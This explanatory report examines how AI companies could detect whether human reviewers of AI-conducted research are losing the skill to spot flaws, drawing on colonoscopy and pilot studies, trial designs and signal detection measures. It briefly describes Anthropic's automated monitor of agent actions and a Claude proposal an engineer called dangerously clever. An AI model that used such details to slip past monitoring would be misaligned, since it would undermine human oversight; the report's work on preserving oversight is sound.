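# Detecting whether human reviewers of AI research have lost evaluative skill

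## What must a reviewer of AI research be able to do, and why might a loss go unseen?

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to do AI research, including writing the code, running the experiments and drafting the results. People, called reviewers here, still decide whether to rely on research done wholly or largely by AI. Reviewers who no longer do AI research themselves may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Some professions, such as nuclear reactor operation, test their members' skills on a schedule, and AI companies could test reviewers similarly.

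Suppose an AI system has designed, run and written up an experiment in which it trained a classifier, a program that here sorts conversations into safe and unsafe. The system set aside 2,000 conversations as a test and trained the classifier on the rest. The write-up reports 82.5 percent accuracy on the test, against 78 percent for an older method, and recommends switching. But the code removed duplicates only within the test data and within the training data, not between them, so 600 of the test conversations also appear in the training data. The classifier had in effect memorised those 600 and got them all right. It got 1,050 of the other 1,400 right, which is 75 percent. If the older method also scores 78 percent on those 1,400, it is more accurate than the classifier on new conversations, and the recommendation is wrong.

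The numbers are invented, but the flaw is a familiar one that researchers call leakage. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives it as an example of an error that an organisation could plant in AI-written analyses to test their reviewers. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the faults that polished output from an automated research pipeline can hide.

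The write-up does not reveal the overlap. To find it, a reviewer has to know why a classifier must be tested on data it was not trained on, and be suspicious enough to read the code that splits the data. The reviewer then has to notice that removing duplicates within the training set and within the test set leaves duplicates across the two. After that, the reviewer has to search for shared conversations, recompute the score without them, and judge how the flaw affects the conclusion. If the older method had scored 70 percent, the same overlap would have inflated the new classifier's score without changing which of the two was better.

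Evaluative skill is the ability to tell sound research from flawed research and to say what the flaw is. Identifying the flaw matters because it determines what gets repaired. If a reviewer rejects this experiment because 2,000 test conversations seem too few, and misses that the real flaw is the overlap, the verdict is right only by luck. Whoever repairs the work will collect more conversations and keep the overlap.

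Any single review ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer flags the work | Reviewer passes the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **The work is sound** | False alarm | Correct pass |

If a reviewer judges 100 experiments, 10 of them flawed, and flags 8 of the flawed ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones, the hit rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. A score called the sensitivity index combines the two. The 2 flawed experiments that the reviewer missed become escaped errors if somebody relies on them.

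### How much of the research AI systems now do

Some of the most detailed public figures are self-reported by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic derived the figure from internal work records, including Slack messages, using a scale developed by the non-profit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Accounts differ slightly on the starting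 point, with The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* giving 1 percent in March, but all describe a rise from almost nothing within about six months.

Later figures come from the papers Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which might be a line or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human edits. The company also concedes that several of its operating metrics have no third-party verification. In November, Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage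 value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing an amended filing, that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, automate safety audits and review code, while its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing.

Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, published an update in early September on its own effort to automate research. Anthropic's percentages may not hold at OpenAI.

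For reviewers, the ratio of AI labour to human labour may matter more than any of these shares. By August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in Anthropic's research organisations worked 19 hours for every human hour, according to a company report on employment cited in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about three minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work surely needs no review, but reviewers are still short of time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described human code review as the new bottleneck inside the company.

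The same month, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Splitting a data set into training and test parts is part of execution, so people are handing over to AI the work in which leakage arises and in which researchers learn to expect it.

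### What Anthropic's staff said about their skills

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. One estimated that their job had shifted more than 70 percent towards reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

Some of those interviewed feared that their skills were fading. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand also reads a good deal of unrelated code and documentation, and this builds an understanding of the whole system. When Claude finds the bug directly, the engineer misses that reading and the understanding it builds. Another interviewee had stopped exploring the settings of new tools and asked the AI instead, and noticed that they lacked expertise as a result.

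Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. One interviewee worried less about no longer being able to do tasks alone than about becoming less able to use AI safely as their skills faded. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

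Others were not worried. One found that AI still made them think problems through. Another admitted to losing software engineering skills but thought the skills could come back if needed. A third thought losing them hardly mattered, doubting that coding would ever return to what it had been. These arguments are reasonable for writing code but weaker for review, because a reviewer needs the skill for as long as anyone relies on the verdict, and flawed work can pass while the skill is coming back. A few engineers sometimes do a task without Claude, even one it could handle, to maintain their skills.

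All this is evidence only of worry, because none of Anthropic's survey answers, interviews or usage logs measured how many flaws anyone could find. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name first, then for estimates, such as the share of work that involved AI twelve months earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a general post on internal channels and 64 came from 207 people whom the research team messaged directly. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. Because they gave their names, employees may also have been inclined to praise the company's product, which would lower reported worry.

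Self-reports of this kind can be very inaccurate. Anthropic cites work by METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. People who make this mistake may well misjudge their skill too. METR (2026) later reviewed different Anthropic staff surveys, on model use, that the company had used in a risk report. It recommended a bigger sample, different framing and finer response options, and urged the company to also report other kinds of evidence.

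### Why ordinary records would not show a loss

A company that relies on its review log could mistake a decline in a reviewer's skill for an improvement in the AI system. In the earlier example, the reviewer checked 100 experiments, 10 of them flawed, and rejected 17 (8 hits and 9 false alarms). If the reviewer's hit rate fell by half, to 4 flaws in 10, the log would show 13 rejections. A manager might notice the change, but a reviewer whose skill had not declined would also reject about 13 experiments if the AI system had improved and only 4 in 100 were flawed.

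The manager could tell these two situations apart only by knowing which of the 87 approved experiments were flawed, and finding that out was the reviewer's job. Nobody records a missed flaw, and it comes to light only if someone builds on the result and something fails.

The decline is even harder to see when an AI checker examines the work alongside the reviewer. Suppose the checker finds 90 percent of flaws, the reviewer finds 80 percent, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 2 flaws in 100. If the reviewer's rate falls to 40 percent, together they miss 6 in 100. The reviewer's unaided detection, the share of flaws they find without the checker's help, has halved, but the combined rate that the company can observe has only fallen from 98 to 94 percent.

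Gan and Gan show how a better checker can both cause a loss of human skill and hide it. In their model, an organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for, and human skill adds less when the checker is good. With the weakest of three checkers, the simulated organisation detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest, detection falls from 99.3 percent to 21.5 percent, because the organisation has stopped keeping any routine work for practice. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, but Gan and Gan also cite doctors whose unaided detection in colonoscopy fell after AI assistance arrived. Whatever the parameters, a score taken while the checker is running cannot by itself show how much skill the person has left, as they point out.

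An approval also looks the same in the log whether the reviewer reran the analysis or only read the checker's summary. Accepting an AI system's verdict without an independent check is called deference, or automation bias. It differs from lost skill because a reviewer who defers might find the overlapping data at once if told to look, whereas one who has lost the skill would look and miss it. The log entry is the same in both cases. Deference may lead to lost skill over time, because a reviewer who stops checking also stops practising.

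Reviewers may also fail to notice their own loss of skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, cites recent findings that people who rely more on AI become less accurate at detecting its errors but stay just as confident.

Collecting more of the usual records would not help much. According to Mint, Anthropic passes every action of its research agents through an automated monitor, which analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch threatening behaviour by agents, so there is little reason to expect either system to stop an honest mistake in dividing a data set.

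### Skill lost and skill never gained

The reviewers discussed so far once had the skill. Tsim and colleagues call losing it deskilling, and distinguish this from never-skilling, in which a person fails to acquire a competence they should have developed. They also describe mis-skilling, in which a person learns something faulty that passes for the real competence. A reviewer who has come to treat a tidy write-up and a clean report from the checker as signs of sound research would be an example of mis-skilling.

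A senior engineer in Anthropic's survey mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had gained by doing software engineering "the hard way". The engineer thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep growing and not simply accept what the model produced. Salatino and colleagues similarly argue that, across science as a whole, automating the early stages of research may remove the friction that builds expertise and leave the next generation unable to identify technical errors. They describe their account of the risks as an intentionally exaggerated upper bound.

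Detecting a loss of skill requires a baseline, which is a measurement of the reviewer's own performance before AI took over most of the execution. Reviewers who entered the field after that have no such baseline, and their scores could stay low and steady across repeated tests. Their scores have to be compared with an outside standard, such as the results of experienced reviewers or a detection rate that the work demands. Many veterans also lack a baseline because nobody tested them in time. Gan and Gan propose measuring expertise before a checking tool arrives, but it is mostly too late for that at a company where AI already does large portions of nearly all research tasks.

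A drop in junior hiring could also hide a loss of skill. Financial Express reported that junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical departments since early 2025. About a third of the machine-learning managers Anthropic surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. With fewer beginners among the reviewers, the average score on a test of evaluative skill could hold steady or rise for some years, although fewer people were learning to do the work.

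## Has unaided checking been seen to weaken under AI assistance?

After doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI tool, they found fewer bowel growths when working without it, though a longer study of the same task found no such decline. Studies of pilots and programmers add indirect evidence. None of these studies followed reviewers of AI research over time. Gan and Gan, who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, cite no study that did, and write that no one has yet measured how people's ability to detect errors in a specific task changes over the long run.

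### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the centres used the tool only on randomly chosen days, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

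The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction so that the doctors could get used to the tool. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), and the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so any decline in their ability would be a loss of skill rather than a failure to learn.

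The detection rate differs from a hit rate because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40 percent of the earlier patients had one and the doctors found it in 71 percent of those cases, the detection rate would be 28.4 percent. If only 31.5 percent of the later patients had one, the same doctors would have a detection rate of 22.4 percent with no loss of skill. The number of rejections in a review log is similarly hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of the reviewed work was flawed.

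The mix of patients did change. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, with and without AI. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because that was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

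Using the tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the later patients, which is also lower than their unaided rate before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing AI with no AI may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unaided arm have already got worse. But the figures could also be explained by the later patients having fewer adenomas, which would lower both the aided and unaided rates.

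### The objections and the reply

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the published objections, citing Ahmad (2025). Besides the change in patients, critics noted that the study did not report withdrawal times, which measure how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Doctors who hurry tend to find fewer adenomas whatever their skill, so these times would have helped to distinguish lower effort from lost skill.

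Critics also objected that 19 doctors are very few. The detection rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the interval for the men includes no change. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary score to follow an unusually high one.

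The last objection is less persuasive. Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile genuine skill loss with the lack of a significant decline in the secondary outcomes. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21 percent fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the data could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

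Other doctors accepted the drop but disputed its meaning. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and shift their attention to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately.

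Three of the study's researchers replied in the same issue. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and said that trials were now needed to determine whether the effect was real. They did not discuss the mix of patients or the withdrawal times.

### A longer study that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI tools in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without them. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half of whom had a colonoscopy with AI and half without, and matched the two groups on patient characteristics. They tracked the doctors' results with a cumulative sum, a running total that bends up or down when performance departs from the expected rate.

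Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before the tool arrived kept up a higher rate in their unaided work, and the weaker doctors showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill. It also notes that the team included developers of the AI system and that the study covered only one centre and no beginners. (The editorial says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake, as all 19 were veterans.)

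Matching made patients comparable between the two kinds of room, but not between 2021 and 2023. The study also had no group of doctors who never used the tool. If the doctors would have improved over three years anyway, through experience or better equipment, that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two studies may not conflict, since one covered three months and the other three years, at different hospitals. In both, doctors still performed about half of the colonoscopies without AI, so they kept practising. A reviewer whose AI checker runs on every experiment gets no such practice, and neither study measured the effect of going without it.

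### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan report a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Margondai and colleagues list the weakened skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Reviewing an experiment relies mostly on cognitive skills like these. Gan and Gan also cite a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which found that unused skills fade faster when the task is cognitive or demands accuracy than when it is physical.

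Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. If reviewing works the same way, a long career of running experiments would not protect someone who had stopped running them from losing skill. The evidence is observational, so pilots with more recent practice may have differed from the others in other ways.

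### Programmers learning a new tool

In a randomised trial summarised by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes each to build two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request, and half worked by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

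The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the hand-coding group averaged 67 percent (Anthropic's chart shows about 65). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Of all the quiz questions, these are the closest to a reviewer's job. Anthropic suggests that the hand-coding group did better because they had run into more errors with Trio and resolved them on their own.

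Scores varied widely within the AI group. Four people who relied on the assistant to debug or verify their code averaged 24 percent, the lowest of any pattern of use, and were the slowest. Seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, about the same as those who worked by hand. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are very small. People also chose how to use the assistant, so stronger engineers may have asked better questions.

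No participant knew Trio before the trial, so it tested learning rather than loss of skill. It is evidence of never-skilling over about an hour, and the quiz came minutes after the task, too soon to show what people would retain. The trial is most relevant to new reviewers, who may learn research methods with an AI assistant from their first day. It does not show whether a reviewer with ten years' experience of splitting data sets will stop noticing leakage.

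### Other reasons why an unaided score might fall

Suppose a company switches off its AI checker for a week, and a reviewer who used to find 8 of every 10 flaws finds only 5. The reviewer may have lost skill or put in less effort, or that week's flaws may have been harder to find.

The company can guard against harder flaws in the later test by drawing the experiments for both tests at random from one pool, using only experiments for which it already knows the answers. It can also give both sets to people who have never used the checker. If their scores fall too, the later experiments are harder.

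Low effort is harder to rule out, because people used to AI help may look less carefully even when it is gone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast scans detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* is the title of a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, listed by Human-AI Coevolution. The reduced persistence could explain the worse performance, because people who give up sooner will score lower even if they have lost no skill.

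To tell lost skill from reduced effort, the company could record how long the reviewer spends and which files they open, then repeat the test with more time and a reward for each flaw found. If the score returns to 8 in 10 at once, the skill was still there. If the reviewer reads the code that splits the data but still misses duplicates that appear in both parts, the skill has probably gone. Even if the skill remains, the company has a problem in its daily work if reviewers can find flaws only when paid extra for each one.

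Deference lowers reviewers' scores when the checker is on and wrong. It cannot directly lower their scores when the checker is off, because there is no verdict to accept. The company can therefore test for deference by giving reviewers work with flaws that the checker misses, and attaching the checker's approval to only some of it. Reviewers who find such flaws on their own but pass them when the checker has approved the work are deferring. Those who miss them either way may lack the skill, or may have skimmed both times.

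### The skilling effect

Comparing the same people before and after they get a checker doesn't isolate the checker's effect, because other things change in the meantime. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the effects that a better comparison should measure. The paper is mainly about doctors who receive recommendations from an algorithm, but its definitions also apply to reviewers.

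They describe each person by a history of 1s and 0s, in which 1 means a decision made with AI, 0 means one made without it, and the last entry is the current decision. For reviewers, let Y be 1 if the current verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three comparisons matter:

- The immediate effect is Y(0, …, 0, 1) − Y(0, …, 0, 0), the change in accuracy when someone who has never had AI gets it for the first time.
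- The habituation effect is Y(1, …, 1, 1) − Y(0, …, 0, 1), the difference between someone who has had AI all along and someone who has just got it.
- The skilling effect is Y(1, …, 1, 0) − Y(0, …, 0, 0), the difference between someone who has just lost AI after using it all along and someone who never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the total effect of having AI all along compared with never having it. The skilling effect, averaged over N reviewers at time t, is:

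λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0) − Yᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0)]

Here i stands for one reviewer. A negative λₜ means that people make worse decisions unaided than they would have if they had never had the AI, which Wang and Baiocchi take to suggest deskilling. A positive value suggests that they have learned from working with the AI. Since the same person can't both have used the AI and never have had it, a trial has to assign people to the two conditions at random and compare the group averages.

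### A trial with staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge. Some people always have AI, some never have it, and the rest either start or stop using it at different times. A company with 80 reviewers could run such a trial over four quarters with eight groups of ten. Every quarter, each reviewer would judge a set of experiments already known to be sound or flawed, in equal numbers. The scores below are invented.

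| Group | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Right verdicts in Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the checker | off | off | off | off | 80% |
| Starts in Q4 | off | off | off | on | 90% |
| Starts in Q3 | off | off | on | on | 88% |
| Starts in Q2 | off | on | on | on | 87% |
| Always has the checker | on | on | on | on | 86% |
| Stops in Q4 | on | on | on | off | 72% |
| Stops in Q3 | on | on | off | off | 75% |
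| Stops in Q2 | on | off | off | off | 78% |

In the fourth quarter, the immediate effect is 90 minus 80, or +10 points. The habituation effect is 86 minus 90, or −4 points, perhaps because long-standing users have begun to defer to the checker. The checker still improves accuracy by 6 points overall, so a company that looked only at assisted work would be satisfied. But the skilling effect is 72 minus 80, or −8 points, so these reviewers would do worse in an outage than if the company had never bought the checker.

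All of these scores come from the fourth quarter. If that quarter's experiments were unusually hard, they would also be hard for the group that never had the checker, and the difficulty would largely cancel out when the groups are compared. Budzyń and colleagues, who had no unexposed group, compared doctors after exposure to AI with the same doctors some months earlier, when the patients were different.

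Comparing only the reviewers who always had the checker with those who had just lost it would make the checker's benefit look like 14 points instead of 6. Trials that randomly switch AI on or off for each decision can lead to a similar mistake, because their unaided decisions come from people who have already adapted to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use.

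In the example, the reviewers who stopped using the checker in the second quarter are nearly back to 80 percent, which hints at recovery. Their skill may have returned with practice, or they may have lost little because they had the checker for only one quarter. Letting some reviewers stop in the fourth quarter and testing them again over the following year would help show which explanation is right.

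The skilling effect alone does not separate lost skill from low effort, since reviewers who have stopped trying would also score below those who never had the checker. To separate them, a company could give the test with a reward to a random half of the reviewers who have just stopped using the checker and a random half of those who never had it. If the reward closes most of the gap between the two groups, the cause was mainly low effort.

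Gan and Gan suggest a simpler trial, in which teams receive a checking tool in random order until all of them have it. The researchers would measure everyone's expertise beforehand and later run controlled tests without the tool. Teams still waiting for the tool would serve as the comparison group until the last team adopts it. Gan and Gan would also assign extra training at random, to replace the practice that the tool removes. If unaided detection declines only in teams without this training, lost practice is the likely cause. They expect a decline only where the tool reduces practice enough to matter, so stable scores despite much less practice would suggest that the skill does not fade quickly.

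Either trial would be awkward to run at an AI company. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same and that one person's access to it does not affect another's decisions, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and reviewers on the same team talk to each other. The company would also have to withhold a useful checker from some reviewers for a year. As with baselines, it is mostly too late to form the group with no history of AI use. A trial of current reviewers could measure only how further use affects their skill, because any earlier loss would lower every group's scores alike.

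## How is a reviewer's skill turned into a number?

A reviewer who flags 80 percent of flawed experiments may be good at finding flaws, or may flag most experiments, flawed or not. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these possibilities. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) traces the theory to radar researchers of the early 1950s, whose method psychologists soon applied to human decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) apply it to people who oversee AI systems.

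### The sensitivity index

Suppose every experiment arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed experiments arouse more on average, but some flawed ones look fine and some sound ones look odd. If you plotted how often each level of suspicion occurs, sound experiments would form one bell curve and flawed experiments another, further to the right and partly overlapping the first. The reviewer flags any experiment above a certain threshold of suspicion.

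The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from sound work at all. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to estimate the distance:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent.

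A second number, c, measures how readily the reviewer flags:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that they flag readily. Here are three invented results for one reviewer:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Later test, skill lost | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
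| Later test, only the threshold changed | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

In the second row, the reviewer finds as many flaws as before, so a company that tracked only the hit rate would see no change. But the reviewer now does this by flagging three times as many sound experiments. If they flagged only 10 percent of sound experiments, they would find about 53 percent of the flaws. In the third row, the hit rate has risen by 10 points, although the reviewer is no better at telling flawed work from sound.

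### When only the threshold moves

Researchers who study misinformation have argued over this distinction. Bad News is an online game meant to teach people to recognise fake news, and early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. But players who had become suspicious of all headlines would also trust the fake ones less. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) describes a reanalysis in which, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true from false. *Helping people spot misinformation* (Stafford) reports that a later reanalysis of 33 studies of such training, with more than 37,000 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. If a company trained its reviewers to be more suspicious and tested them only on flawed work, it could wrongly conclude that they had become better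 at telling sound work from flawed work.

AI advice can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. People who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d'. Another group used the AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation, and their threshold stayed close to that of people who worked alone.

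Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, although all their participants were members of the public. Each person judged only 20 sets, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. Still, a company should track c alongside d' when it introduces a checker, because the kinds of mistakes reviewers make may change while their accuracy stays the same.

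### Testing with and without the checker

Gan and Gan propose a protocol for separating the reviewers' contribution from the checker's. The organisation first specifies the class of flaw that reviewers must find and the information they would still have if the checker failed. It then assembles cases the reviewers have not seen, with an answer key established by other people. If natural flaws are too rare, it can use planted ones. The reviewers judge cases with and without the checker, and the checker judges the same cases alone.

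One of their simulated organisations has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent throughout:

| | Flaws found | d' | d' squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.500 | 6.25 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The comparison uses the square of d' because the squares add when evidence is independent. If two equally good reviewers pool independent impressions of an experiment, their chance errors partly cancel and d' grows by a factor of √2, so its square doubles. In the table, 2.71 and 6.25 add up to 8.96, so the reviewers are using all the evidence the checker gives them and losing none of their own. People without the relevant training would score 0.25 on the same scale, so the reviewers' expertise accounts for 2.46 of their 2.71.

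Suppose the same reviewers found only 80.4 percent of flaws with the checker's help. Their squared d' would be 6.25, and the checker would appear to add only 3.54, which is 2.71 less than it could. This shortfall equals the reviewers' squared d' without the checker. They would get this result if they copied every verdict from the checker. They would also get it without deferring at all if they noticed only signs of trouble that the checker had already taken into account.

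The shortfall therefore measures the combined effect of deference and overlap. To estimate the overlap, the company can compare the reviewers' unaided verdicts with the checker's, flaw by flaw. The reviewers miss half of the flaws and the checker misses about a fifth, so if their misses were unrelated, about 10 percent of the flaws would be missed by both. If that figure is 18 percent, their misses overlap heavily, and the reviewers could add little even if they never deferred.

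A shortfall can also arise because the checker reports only pass or fail, so reviewers can't tell a confident pass from a doubtful one. Gan and Gan note that their sum is exact only for a checker that gives a graded score. Reviewers may also do better with the checker than the sum predicts, which suggests that the reviewer and the checker each make the other's evidence more useful.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats deference as a detection task in which a person has to tell the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice. The person's readiness to accept advice is then the decision threshold. In the paper's model, accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. So as AI checkers improve, reviewers could get better results by deferring more.

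Scoring the checker alone also helps the company explain a drop in the combined score, which it might otherwise blame on the reviewers. If the company repeats that test on new cases from current work and the checker's d' falls, the work has probably drifted into areas that the checker handles badly.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d' at about 0.25 for reviewers like theirs, who find 50 percent of flaws with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A measured d' of 1.645 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.15 to 2.14. At the same false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to finding 31 to 69 percent of flaws.

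Detecting a change is harder because both test scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is about 0.35, so d' has to fall by roughly 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. A fall from 2.12 to 1.37 is just large enough. In Gan and Gan's example, one period without practice lowers d' from 1.645 to about 1.53, which is far too little for such a test to detect.

A radiologist who reads a scan in minutes can manage these numbers. If reviewing one AI-run experiment takes four hours, 200 cases take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A reviewer who used 5 percent of an 1,800-hour year for tests would need nearly nine years to finish, and a d' calculated from nine years of reviews cannot show when the skill declined. At two days per review, the test would take 400 working days.

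More clean cases would improve precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from them when the false-alarm rate is low. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. But clean experiments also take hours to review, and a conscientious reviewer may spend the longest on them, looking for flaws that aren't there.

A company could use short extracts, such as the code that splits a data set. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each would need 50 hours for 200 extracts. But an extract shows the reviewer where to look, which they would have to work out themselves in a full review.

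The company can also pool results across reviewers. If 20 reviewers each spend 40 hours judging five flawed and five clean experiments, the company gets 200 verdicts. If the same people take part each time, the pooled results can reveal a decline across the team, but not which members are declining. Pooling the verdicts of people with different thresholds also tends to understate their typical d'.

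Reviewers could also state how confident they are in each verdict. Seabrooke and colleagues had people rate headlines on a seven-point scale, then calculated hit and false-alarm rates with the threshold set at each point in turn. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the rates a person could achieve at different thresholds. Ratings provide more information about each case than a yes or no.

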